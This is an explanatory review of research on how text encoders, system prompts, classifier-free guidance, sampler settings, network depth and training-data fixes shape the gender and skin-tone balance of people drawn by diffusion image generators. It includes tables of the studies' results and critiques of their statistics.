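Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. They took captions from four collections of captioned pictures, choosing those that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being, and replaced that word with "woman" or "man". For a fifth set, ChatGPT wrote sentences about professions, and the researchers put "female" or "male" before the profession. The five sets produced about 73,000 triplets of prompts.

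They compared the neutral version with the other two at three stages: the text embedding, the finished latent, and the picture. The table shows the results for 418 captions from Google's Conceptual Captions. SSIM compares the structure of two pictures, and DINO, a network, compares their content.

| Neutral prompt compared with | Text embedding | Finished latent | Picture (SSIM) | Picture (DINO) |
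|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Diffusion 1.4* | | | | |
| Woman | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Man | 0.931 | 0.798 | 0.543 | 0.576 |
| *Stable Diffusion 2.0* | | | | |
| Woman | 0.980 | 0.767 | 0.543 | 0.545 |
| Man | 0.982 | 0.790 | 0.571 | 0.581 |
| *Stable Diffusion 2.1* | | | | |
| Woman | 0.980 | 0.755 | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| Man | 0.982 | 0.782 | 0.552 | 0.566 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine one at every stage, in all three models and all five sets of prompts. The profession sentences gave this result even though they used "male" rather than "man". This counts against one possible explanation for the text stage, that English writers have long used "man" to mean any person.

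The extended version of the study, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), repeated the test with one caption and 1,000 seeds. The neutral pictures were again closer to the masculine ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the rest of the process. Their figures are weaker evidence for where the bias originates than for its persistence. In version 1.4, the text embedding was closer to "man" by 0.022. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use a different encoder, the gap was only 0.002, yet the gap in the pictures was no smaller. Similarities from two encoders aren't on the same scale, so this comparison doesn't rule out the encoder as the source. But the denoising network may also have learned to treat "person" as "man" from its own training pictures, in which case both components would show the same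 bias without one causing it in the other.

Like Ghosh and Caliskan's similarity scores, these figures don't show how many of the people were men.

### Objects that the prompt doesn't mention

Wu and colleagues also used a detection program to list the objects in each picture. If an object appears $C_m$ times in pictures from the masculine prompts and $C_f$ times in pictures from the same number of feminine prompts, its bias score is

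$$BS = \frac{C_m}{C_m + C_f}$$

A score of 0.5 means the object appears equally often with both. In version 2.0, with captions from the Flickr30k collection, suits scored 0.98 and baseball teams 0.91, while salads scored 0.22 and families 0.11. The objects in neutral pictures were also closer to those in the masculine pictures.

Objects named in the prompt usually appeared about equally often for men and women. The differences were mainly in objects the model added, such as clothes, belongings and backgrounds. The exception was COCO, the largest set of captions, where named objects differed too. The smaller sets may have had too few named objects to reveal a small difference. Still, the pattern supports the study's advice that users who want less stereotyped surroundings should describe them.

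The detection program could have caused some of the difference. If it is more likely to label someone on a golf course a "golfer" when that person is a man, the word will get a high score even when the scenes are alike.

Older versions of Stable Diffusion therefore placed men and women in different surroundings even when the prompt had no style word, and the same tendency could explain part of a high StyleGender score.

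### Whether a skewed embedding causes skewed pictures

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, argue that a generator can't be fair unless its text embeddings are unbiased. Their proof compares the pictures a model draws for a plain prompt $b$, such as "nurse", with those for the same prompt plus an attribute $a$, such as "woman nurse". The total variation distance, $TV$, is 0 if the two prompts produce the same mix of pictures and 1 if the mixes have nothing in common. Kuchlous and colleagues show that

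$$TV(p_b, p_{a+b}) \le \sqrt{T}\,L\,\lVert e(a+b) - e(b) \rVert$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $T$ is the length of the denoising process, and $L$ limits how much the network's output can change when the embedding changes. If "nurse" and "woman nurse" have nearly identical embeddings, the right-hand side is close to zero. The model must then draw almost the same pictures for both, which leaves almost no room for men.

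Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the proof applies only when the two embeddings are extremely close. Wu and colleagues' table gives a similarity of 0.982 between "person" and "man" and 0.980 between "person" and "woman", and these don't seem high enough. If they were, "man" and "woman" would both produce nearly the same pictures as "person", and therefore nearly the same pictures as each other, which they don't. The proof therefore shows that an extreme bias in the embedding must bias the output, but it doesn't show what a moderate bias does.

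In the same paper, Kuchlous and colleagues address the moderate case by training a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among the nurses, philosophers and generic people. They encoded the labels with older word embeddings learned from news articles, in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" (0.44) than to "man" (0.26), and "philosopher" was closer to "man" (0.29) than to "woman" (0.18). "Person" was about equally close to both.

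Women made up 59.6% of the nurses the model drew, 50.4% of the people and 44.6% of the philosophers. The training pictures were balanced, so they can't explain the difference. The model probably learned what to draw for "woman" and applied some of it to "nurse", because the text encoder represented the two words with similar numbers.

This is the most direct evidence that an encoder can add skew, but it comes from few pictures. Two reviewers could label only 109 of the 170 nurses and 130 of the 170 philosophers, because many pictures were too poor to label. The 95% confidence interval for philosophers runs from about 36% to 53%, so that result alone could be chance. The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is less likely to be chance, because its interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. Training the same model again with neutral embeddings would be a useful control.

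In full-sized models, the evidence is correlational. Kuchlous and colleagues found only a mild correlation between gender bias in the embeddings and gender bias in the pictures, across 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1. *LightFair* (2025), a paper on correcting text encoders, reports a clear trend across 80 occupations, with 500 pictures for each. The larger the difference between an occupation embedding's closeness to pictures of men and its closeness to pictures of women, the more skewed the output was.

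Neither correlation isolates the encoder, because the denoising network could have learned the same associations from its own training pictures.

*LightFair* also concludes that the denoising network widens the encoder's gap, because the difference in similarity was larger between pictures than between prompts. But CLIP similarities between texts and between pictures have different ranges, so the larger difference could come from the change of scale.

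### Why the starting noise matters too

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which Stable Diffusion 1.5 determines whether the prompt "a photo of a person" produces a man or a woman. They labelled the generated images, then trained simple classifiers to predict each label from the activity in different layers of the denoising network.

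Predictions were more accurate after the self-attention layers, where regions of the picture influence one another, than after the cross-attention layers, where the text comes in. Zaleska and colleagues then pushed the activity towards a randomly chosen gender. Doing this after self-attention cut the imbalance from 0.564 to 0.085, on a scale where 0 means equal shares, compared with only 0.365 after cross-attention. They infer that the choice of gender comes from the starting noise and that self-attention turns it into a consistent person.

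This result is compatible with the evidence for the encoder's influence. The text embedding is identical for every picture made from one prompt, so it can't explain why one picture shows a man and the next a woman, but it can affect how often each appears. Changing the embedding while keeping a large set of seeds fixed would measure that effect.

### Biased embeddings also bias the scores

Developers often use CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a picture and its prompt, to check whether the two match. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses and scored each one against both "doctor" and "nurse".

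| Prompt | Photographs of men | Photographs of women |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 |

By these figures, a model that drew only women for "nurse" would score 0.833, while one that drew equal numbers of men and women would score about 0.80, so a developer who chose the higher-scoring model would get the more stereotyped one.

Kuchlous and colleagues suggest scoring each picture against "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the higher score. In their test, this made the score almost independent of the share of men. The method needs a list of groups in advance, and it would still favour one group if CLIP matched that group's pictures to their own label more closely than it matched the other group's.

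The same bias could have shaped the training data through LAION's CLIP filter, which was probably more likely to remove a photograph captioned "nurse" if the nurse was a man. This test used hand-picked photographs of two jobs, so it doesn't show how many pictures LAION lost this way.

### Language models as encoders

When a generator uses a large language model as its encoder, the developer might use a standing instruction, called the system prompt, to make the model add detail about colours, quantities and positions. The instruction affects the internal numbers that the language model passes to the image generator, even if the model doesn't rewrite the user's prompt.

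In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators of this type with four that use CLIP and T5. They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to a long description, and made ten pictures from each prompt. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score measures how far the results are from equal shares, on a scale from 0 to 1.

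The generators with language models had higher average scores at every level of detail. Park and colleagues used two other judges to repeat the scoring for six of the models.

| Generator | Text encoder | Bias score, InternVL3 as judge | Bias score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
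| Flux.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Flux.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The gap between the two types is small compared with the scores, and with GPT-4o as the judge, Flux.1 Kontext scored higher than SANA. The generators also differ in size, training pictures and developer, so the comparison can't show that the language model caused the gap. Testing this would require two generators trained on the same pictures with different encoders.

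The high scores also need careful interpretation, because Park and colleagues used an equal split across three gender categories as the standard. A model that drew equal numbers of men and women, and nobody in the third category, would get a gender score of about 0.5.

Scores also rose as prompts became longer. Ferreira similarly got uniform pictures from long scenarios. Part of the rise occurred because a language model wrote the longest prompts and sometimes added words such as "his" or "woman". One such word can fix the gender in all ten pictures.

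### Removing the hidden instructions

A system prompt is easier to test than an encoder because a researcher can delete it without changing anything else. Park and colleagues removed the system prompt from two generators. They also tried FairPro, in which the language model writes a new instruction for each prompt to avoid stereotypes.

| Generator and instruction | Average bias score | Gender bias score |
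|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Image* | | |
| Default | 0.902 | 0.925 |
| None | 0.890 | 0.917 |
| FairPro | 0.844 | 0.816 |
| *SANA 1.5* | | |
| Default | 0.876 | 0.906 |
| None | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| FairPro | 0.790 | 0.771 |

Deleting the default instruction lowered the average by only about 0.01 in each model, and SANA's gender score went up. The default instructions therefore explain very little of the skew in these two generators. FairPro had a larger effect without changing the image generator, so changes on the text side can shift who appears in the pictures, although an instruction can reduce a skew it didn't cause. Wording also matters, since a fixed fairness instruction made the scores for plain occupation prompts slightly worse in both models.

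Removing the default instruction changed the embeddings much more than the pictures. With the instruction, the average similarity was 0.712 for male terms and 0.682 for female ones, a gap of 0.030. Without it, the gap shrank by more than half, to 0.013. The pictures hardly changed, so a shift in an embedding doesn't prove a shift in the output.

Park and colleagues also had the language model turn its internal representations of neutral prompts back into text. This text often contained gendered words that the user hadn't typed, and its demographic attributes matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that bias arises in the text stage and carries over into the picture.

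The 64% is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose 70% of the decoded texts described a man and 80% of the pictures showed one. Even if the two were unrelated, they would agree 62% of the time. The real figure also covers other attributes, so its chance level could be higher or lower. Most of these generators also never produce the decoded text when they make a picture. Park and colleagues use it only to inspect the embedding.

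Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, also traced bias mainly to a language model. But the language model they examined generates the picture itself, piece by piece, so their result doesn't carry over to a model that only encodes the prompt.

### When the picture changes the text

In Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, joint attention lets the emerging picture change the encoded prompt. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this change in Stable Diffusion 3. For each occupation, it compared three runs from the same seed, one with a neutral prompt, one with the stereotypical attribute added, and one with the opposite attribute added. Early in generation, the text features of the neutral prompt moved towards those of the stereotypical prompt and stayed there.

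Chen and colleagues interpret this as a loop in which the emerging picture pulls the text features towards the stereotype, and the text features then reinforce the stereotype in the picture. But the text features also pass through the network's own layers, which could shift them without the picture's influence. Repeating the three runs with the picture's influence on the text blocked would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, an audit of a newer model should measure the text features both before and during denoising, since features that look balanced at the start may not stay balanced.

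### Where the encoder's own bias comes from

A skew in the text embedding arises before image generation begins, but the encoder may have learned it from its own training data. The conclusions a researcher can draw therefore depend on the version of Stable Diffusion.

In the 2.x versions, the encoder and the denoising network both learned from LAION data, so a skew in that data could affect the output through both. Correcting the training data for only one might leave the skew in the other. In the 1.x versions, the encoder is a plausible source of the skew if its embedding of a word favours men while LAION pairs that word equally with men and women. Outsiders cannot trace the skew further because OpenAI has not published the encoder's training data.

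### What a style word does to the embedding

CLIP's embeddings contain information about style. *Name Your Style* (2022) compared the embeddings of artists' names with those of paintings, and each name matched its own artist's work best. That comparison didn't cover gender, and Wu and colleagues' triplets varied the gender word but not the style, so neither study can show whether adding "Rococo" moves the embedding of "lawyer" towards that of "female lawyer".

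The triplet method extends easily to this question. Let $e$, $e_f$ and $e_m$ be the embeddings of "a portrait of a lawyer" and its female and male versions, and let $e'$, $e'_f$ and $e'_m$ be the same three with "Rococo" added. The shift towards women is

$$S = \left[\cos(e', e'_f) - \cos(e', e'_m)\right] - \left[\cos(e, e_f) - \cos(e, e_m)\right]$$

Longer prompts share more words, which pushes all the similarities towards 1 and can change $S$ on its own. A researcher should therefore compare "Rococo" with a neutral phrase of the same length, then generate pictures to see whether women appear more often with styles that have a larger $S$.

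Word order allows a sharper test. CLIP processes text from left to right, so in "a portrait of a lawyer, Rococo style" the numbers for "lawyer" are the same as in the plain prompt, and any effect of the style must come through the tokens that follow. In "a Rococo portrait of a lawyer", the style can change the numbers for "lawyer". A researcher could make pictures from this second prompt, then make them again with the same seeds, replacing only the numbers for "lawyer" with those from the plain prompt. If the share of women returned to its level under the plain prompt, the style word would have worked by changing how the encoder represents "lawyer". If the share stayed the same, the effect would come from the other tokens, including "Rococo", and from what the denoising network learned to draw for them.

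## Testing what the sampler adds

The sampler is the easiest part of a generator to test, because a researcher can change its settings without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. If the same model then produces a different share of women for the same prompt, the settings caused the difference. The most studied settings are the guidance scale, the number of steps, and the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds as it runs.

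### How guidance works

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the form of guidance that most text-to-image models now use. During training, the developer leaves out the caption for a random portion of the pictures, so the network also learns to remove noise without a prompt. At each sampling step, the network then makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

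$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z,c) + w\left[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture and $w$ is the guidance weight. If $w$ is 0, the sampler uses the ordinary estimate. A higher weight exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

The effect on the people in the pictures follows in three steps:

1. Each noise estimate gives a direction in which the picture becomes more probable. With the prompt, that means a higher $p(z \mid c)$, and without it, a higher $p(z)$.
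2. The difference in brackets therefore points towards pictures with a high ratio $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to $p(c \mid z)$, the probability that a picture like $z$ goes with the prompt.
3. Adding this direction $w$ times to the ordinary one aims for the distribution

$$\tilde p(z \mid c) \propto p(z \mid c)\,p(c \mid z)^w$$

Guidance shifts the output towards pictures that are easy to recognise as examples of the prompt. If a suit, a shelf of law books and a man's face each make a picture easier to recognise as one of a lawyer, guidance makes all three more common.

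### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women, but 70% of its lawyers are men. (Seshadri and colleagues found a similar share of men, about 71%, in training pictures with "attorney" in the caption.) Men are then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as common among lawyers as in the dataset as a whole, and women are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as common.

With $w = 1$, the weight for men is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 and for women 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The share of men is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.18), or about 84%.Setting $w = 2$ multiplies each weight by its ratio again, giving 1.372 and 0.108, and raises the share of men to about 93%.

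The result depends on who appears in the rest of the data. The last column below shows the result for the same lawyers if men made up 80% of all the people in the dataset.

| Guidance weight $w$ | Men among lawyers, if 50% of all people are men | Men among lawyers, if 80% of all people are men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | 93% | 44% |
| 6.5 | 99.8% | 7% |

In the last column, women make up a larger share of lawyers than of the rest of the data, so a picture is more recognisable as a lawyer if it shows a woman. Guidance then turns a male majority into a female one. "Typical" in this calculation means more common among lawyers than among everyone else, which need not mean most common among lawyers.

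Most Stable Diffusion software sets a guidance scale equal to $w + 1$, so a scale of 1 means no guidance and the common setting of 7.5 means $w = 6.5$. At that setting, the calculation predicts almost complete uniformity, but real guided sampling only approximates the calculation.

Ho and Salimans knew that guidance reduces variety. In their tests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the generated pictures matched the real ones best at a guidance weight of only 0.1 or 0.3, while weights of 4 or more gave the most recognisable pictures. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where the data underrepresents some groups.

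### Models trained on a known skew

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on data whose skew they set themselves, so they knew the exact baseline without having to search for matching captions.

One dataset contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one version, 90% of the pictures of each digit had that digit's assigned colour. Another dataset contained faces labelled "young" or "old", and 95% or 99.5% of the pictures, depending on the experiment, showed young women or old men. Roos and colleagues gave each model a digit or an age and counted how many of the pictures it generated had the colour or gender usually paired with it in the training data.

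Images generated with low guidance and few steps followed the pattern less often than the training images did, while images generated with high guidance followed it more often. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the skew in its data, depending on the settings.

With ten digits and ten colours, Roos and colleagues found that strong guidance amplified pure colours such as red and green but suppressed orange, rose, violet and grey. Grey was the colour assigned to the digit 9, yet none of the nines they show for a guidance weight of 12 had a grey background.

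The idealised calculation predicts that guidance will put grey behind nearly all the nines, because grey appears behind 90% of nines but only about 10% of all digits. In practice, the sampler changes the colour gradually, and guidance pushes it away from the average of all the colours, which is grey. Strong guidance might push out other intermediate features, such as medium skin tones, in the same way, but this experiment tested only colours.

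### Why real guidance departs from the calculation

The calculation reweights finished pictures, whereas a real sampler applies guidance to noisy ones at every step. Two standard samplers are DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which doesn't have to. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the two produce different distributions under guidance, and that neither produces the idealised distribution.

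In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that, for two simplified kinds of data, stronger guidance draws more pictures from the edge of the range that fits the prompt. If the network's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes pictures outside that range, which helps explain why very high settings distort them.

Guidance can also reduce a rarer group's share early in the process. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analysed prompts that allow several distinct kinds of picture. At first, noise hides the differences between the kinds, so guidance pulls every picture towards their weighted average. If 70% of the lawyers in a model's pictures are men, this average is closer to the pictures of men. By the time the kinds separate, few pictures are close enough to the rarer kind to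 end up there, and guidance no longer changes which kind a picture will become. Late in the process, guidance makes pictures of the same kind more alike.

Jin and colleagues varied the guidance strength for prompts such as "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Strong guidance throughout, or only at the start, gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied layouts. They didn't test gender or ethnicity, so applying their results to lawyers is an inference.

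In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B, without guidance, produced two versions of a picture about equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated 512 pictures per prompt at each guidance scale from the same starting noise. As guidance increased, one version became more common, but the other never disappeared.

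Pfrommer and colleagues predicted which version would gain by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise and looking at what the model then drew. The version that gains isn't necessarily the majority in the data. By the same reasoning, a model that draws equal numbers of men and women without guidance might draw unequal numbers at its normal guidance setting.

### Guidance across 33 occupations

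*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) directly tested how guidance affects the gender of the people generated. It used the prompt "A photo of the face of a [occupation]" for 33 occupations and measured the share of women at five guidance scales. The models included Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2.

The share of women changed with the guidance scale, mainly at the low end. In FLUX.2, the gender split for some occupations became extremely skewed even within the recommended range of 3 to 5. A modified form of guidance kept the shares more stable at similar image quality. These results fit the finding that guidance can shift the output only up to a limit, since raising an already high scale seems to change little.

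The study measures the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across the five guidance scales, but part of that gap is due to chance. With 100 independent pictures per scale and a true share of 50%, the highest and lowest results would differ by about 12 points on average even if guidance had no effect. Using the same starting noise at every scale would reduce this error.

### Steps and added noise

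Roos and colleagues also varied the number of steps. When the sampler added fresh noise, using few steps made the digit models follow the colour pattern less often than their training data did, and using many steps made them follow it more often. For one digit model, they report a range from 46% to 74% with little visible change in quality, although the chart they cite shows much higher values. For faces, where 95% of the training data followed the pattern, the range was only about 93% to 96%.

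In the digit experiments, the noise level fell from 80 to 0, and fresh noise changed the result only if the sampler added it between levels of about 40 and 5. Above 40 the colour wasn't yet settled, and below 5 only details were left to refine. In ten example pictures, the final colour was usually recognisable at a level of about 15. The gender of a generated face may settle at a different noise level.

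Fresh noise produced fewer rare cases, and more noise meant a stronger skew. Roos and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to a finished picture lead to a common case, so a random jump between paths usually lands on such a path. This is plausible, but they didn't track individual pictures to see how often such jumps happen.

In the small models, the number of steps had an effect only when the sampler added noise. Stable Diffusion behaved differently.

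### The lawyers in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Roos and colleagues generated images from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" using the DDIM sampler with no fresh noise. They varied the number of steps from 6 to 250 and used a vision-language model to classify each person as male or not. With more steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%.

The share of women among the pictured lawyers fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain this. There were 5,990 pictures at 6 steps, and even the smallest set, 673 pictures at 250 steps, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.5% women if its share was 1.3%. The trend was similar when the sampler added noise.

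Labelling errors are a more serious concern, because pictures made in six steps are rougher. If the vision-language model mistook 4% of the men in them for women, that would account for the whole difference. Roos and colleagues kept only pictures with a single clear face, which helps. They also scored quality with a program trained on people's preferences. The scores soon levelled off while the share of men kept rising, so poor quality can't easily explain the later part of the trend.

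Fresh noise can't explain this result, because the sampler added none. Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on that push some pictures towards rarer cases, and that later steps then turn these into normal-looking pictures.

Roos and colleagues tested one occupation with one prompt and didn't vary Stable Diffusion's guidance. They also left out a training-data baseline because it would have required matching the captions to the prompt, as Seshadri and colleagues did.

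Without matching the captions, the share of men for "attorney" in a sample of LAION was 71%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was at least 24 points above that at every step count, so the number of steps explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough because matching the captions would probably shrink the gap, and the sample isn't exactly the data used for version 2.1.

### Which setting shows what the model learned?

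If one trained model can give several different shares, it isn't obvious which to compare with the training data. Roos and colleagues argue for the share the model would give with a very large number of sampling steps, because the sampler then follows the equations almost exactly.

A test of what the network learned should also turn off guidance, because guidance changes the sampler's target distribution. With guidance off and enough steps, a perfectly trained network would in theory give the same shares whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise. A researcher could run both versions and treat any difference as a sign of errors in the network's estimates.

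Someone who wants to know what users see should use the default settings rather than turn guidance off. Pictures made without guidance are also often poor, which makes them harder to label.

Sampler settings affect how to interpret small amounts of amplification. After matching captions to prompts, Seshadri and colleagues still found an average amplification of 4.35 points in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In version 2.1, changing only the number of steps moved the share of lawyers by almost as much. Amplification of that size could therefore grow or shrink with a different sampler, so an audit should report its guidance scale, sampler and step count.

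This test doesn't work on some models. Developers often train a faster model to imitate the output of a guided one, a method called distillation. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the faster model inherits any skew that guidance produced. Lowering the guidance scale doesn't remove that skew, because the skew is now part of the network.

### Deeper networks

The depth of the denoising network, meaning its number of encoding blocks, may also matter. Each block turns the picture into a more abstract summary. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained models of different depths, without text prompts, on CelebA, the same celebrity faces that Zhang and colleagues used. They generated 10,000 pictures per model.

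| Model | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Training data | 41.7% |
| 2 blocks | 40.3% |
| 2 blocks, enlarged | 40.9% |
| 3 blocks | 39.2% |
| 4 blocks | 37.2% |
| 5 blocks | 30.4% |
| 6 blocks | 28.9% |

The enlarged two-block model had almost as many parameters as the six-block one, yet it stayed close to the data. This suggests that the six-block model departed from the data because of its depth rather than its size. Hakemi and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten sixes and nines. They argue that a more abstract summary merges rare cases with nearby common ones.

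Sampling error is about 1 point, so it can't explain a 13-point gap. Differences between training runs might explain some of it, because a second six-block model trained from a new random start could give a different result. Training several models at each depth would show how much the results vary.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found only small gender shifts on the same faces and larger shifts with a smaller network. The two teams used different networks and may have used different sampling settings, which can also change the shares. Training networks of several depths and running each with several samplers would separate these effects.

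The deeper models' pictures were also more varied overall, even as the share of men fell, so an audit that measures only visual variety could miss a growing gender skew. Guidance, by contrast, tends to reduce variety.

Training length is another possible cause. Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.1 with 1.4 can't isolate its effect, because the aesthetic filter also changed the data. To test its effect, a developer could save copies of one model at regular points during training and give them all the same prompts, seeds and settings.

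### Does guidance strengthen a style's typical figure?

Strong guidance may make a style's typical figure more likely to appear. This is an inference from the results above, because none of these studies varied guidance and a style word together.

Suppose women make up 60% of the people in Rococo training pictures and 50% of people overall. In the idealised calculation, women's share under the prompt "a Rococo painting of a person" would be about 69% at $w = 1$ and 77% at $w = 2$. The images from a short style prompt could then be more skewed than the training pictures in that style, even if the network had learned those pictures perfectly.

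However, guidance acts on the whole prompt. In "a Rococo painting of a lawyer", the style may make a woman more likely while the profession makes a man more likely, so the result would depend on how the network combines them.

Guidance could also affect how the people look. If it makes pictures of the same kind more alike, Rococo women might more often appear in the same silk dress in front of the same garden. That uniformity could raise PixelSGA by itself.

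A researcher could test whether guidance strengthens a style's effect on gender by generating "a painting of a person" and "a Rococo painting of a person" from the same seeds at several guidance scales. If it does, the gap in the share of women between the two prompts should widen as the scale rises. The researcher should also repeat the comparison using only those pictures from the Rococo prompt that clearly look Rococo, because at low scales some may not.

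## Changing the data, and testing whether the fix survives a style prompt

A developer who blames the training data for a skew can filter the pictures, reweight them, rewrite their captions or add new pictures. Any of these fixes might balance the people a model draws for "a lawyer" but not for "a Baroque painting of a lawyer", and few developers have tested whether the balance holds when the prompt names a style.

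### Filtering and reweighting

Filtering unwanted pictures, such as explicit ones, out of a dataset can also change how often each group appears in it. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter for explicit content removes 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men. That leaves 400 pictures of women and 475 of men, so the share of women falls from 50% to 46%. This kind of loss could explain why the bias of DALL-E 2 grew when OpenAI removed explicit images from its training data.

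Reweighting makes the remaining pictures count for more in training. If a fraction $k_g$ of group $g$'s pictures passed the filter, each of them gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{1}{k_g}$$

In the example, each woman's picture counts 1.25 times and each man's 1.05 times, which restores the even split.

Reweighting can restore the total number of women and still leave too few in a particular style. Suppose 100 of the 500 women were in paintings, and the filter removed 80 of them because it misclassified painted nudes as pornography. The remaining 20 count as 25 after reweighting, a quarter of the original number. The model would train on the right total but learn "Rococo" from far fewer women. To avoid this, a developer would have to calculate the weights separately for each style, but even that can't restore a kind of picture the filter removed completely.

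Stable Diffusion offers a rough real-world comparison, since Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for the 2.x versions. Luccioni and colleagues found fewer women in images from version 2 than in images from 1.4, while Gupta and Brown found no real difference between 2.1 and 1.5. The text encoder changed at the same time, so neither result isolates the filter's effect.

### Why more data may not help

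Collecting more pictures from the web mostly reproduces the same imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix of people in CC12M and in LAION-400M, which is about thirty times as large. A larger dataset contains more examples of rare combinations, such as women lawyers in Baroque paintings, but their share of the data stays about the same, so they help only if the developer gives them more weight.

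### Balanced synthetic pictures

Developers can also generate pictures that their training data lacks. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) combined 170 professions and 57 ethnicities with different genders, ages, clothes and places. GPT-3.5 turned the combinations into fuller descriptions, and Stable Diffusion XL made about 89,000 pictures from them, split roughly equally between men and women.

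They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL on these pictures, once with captions that named each person's ethnicity and gender and once with captions that left both out. To test the models, they generated ten pictures for each of 340 prompts that didn't mention ethnicity or gender. A vision-language model, BLIP-2, labelled the results.

| Model and fine-tuning captions | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
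|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Diffusion 1.5* | | | | |
| Original model | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| Ethnicity and gender left out | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Ethnicity and gender named | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| *Stable Diffusion XL* | | | | |
| Original model | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Ethnicity and gender left out | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Ethnicity and gender named | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |

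Both sets of captions described the same pictures, so the comparison also tests recaptioning. Leaving gender out of the captions, rather than naming it, raised the share of women by 14 points in version 1.5 and by 7 in XL. This supports Seshadri and colleagues' advice to make captions resemble real prompts more closely.

Which captions work best still depends on the model. Version 1.5 came closest to equal shares of men and women when the captions named gender, and overshot to 61% women when they didn't. XL's shares barely changed with either kind of caption. Esposito and colleagues leave open why the two models differ.

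Their fairness measure would not detect an overshoot toward women, because it divides the share of women by the share of men and accepts any ratio of at least 0.8. At 61% women the ratio is 1.57, which passes, and a model that drew no men at all would also pass. The averages could also hide opposite skews, such as all-female nurses and all-male mechanics.

In a second experiment, Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.5 either on about 11,900 pictures of people with one skin tone or on 35,600 pictures split equally among light, medium and dark skin. After training on the balanced set, the model produced light skin 39% of the time, medium 26% and dark 34%. Training on all 89,000 pictures gave a less even result, so the mix of skin tones mattered more than the number of pictures.

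These skin-tone figures are unreliable, however. BLIP-2 both sorted the training pictures and labelled the generated ones, but on a set of 750 pictures it matched human labels for skin tone only 63.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for gender. When the model was trained only on pictures BLIP-2 had labelled medium-skinned, BLIP-2 labelled 66% of the generated pictures light-skinned.

The fine-tuning did not harm image quality. People preferred the faces from the fine-tuned version 1.5 in 64% of paired comparisons, perhaps because it had learned from pictures generated by a better model.

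Synthetic pictures also pass on the tendencies of the model that made them. Wilson and colleagues found that XL drew unusually uniform skin tones within each group. One of the two clothing options in the prompts was "wearing ethnic clothes", so a model fine-tuned on these pictures might draw more people with dark skin but put them in traditional dress at the office. Esposito and colleagues didn't measure how the groups looked.

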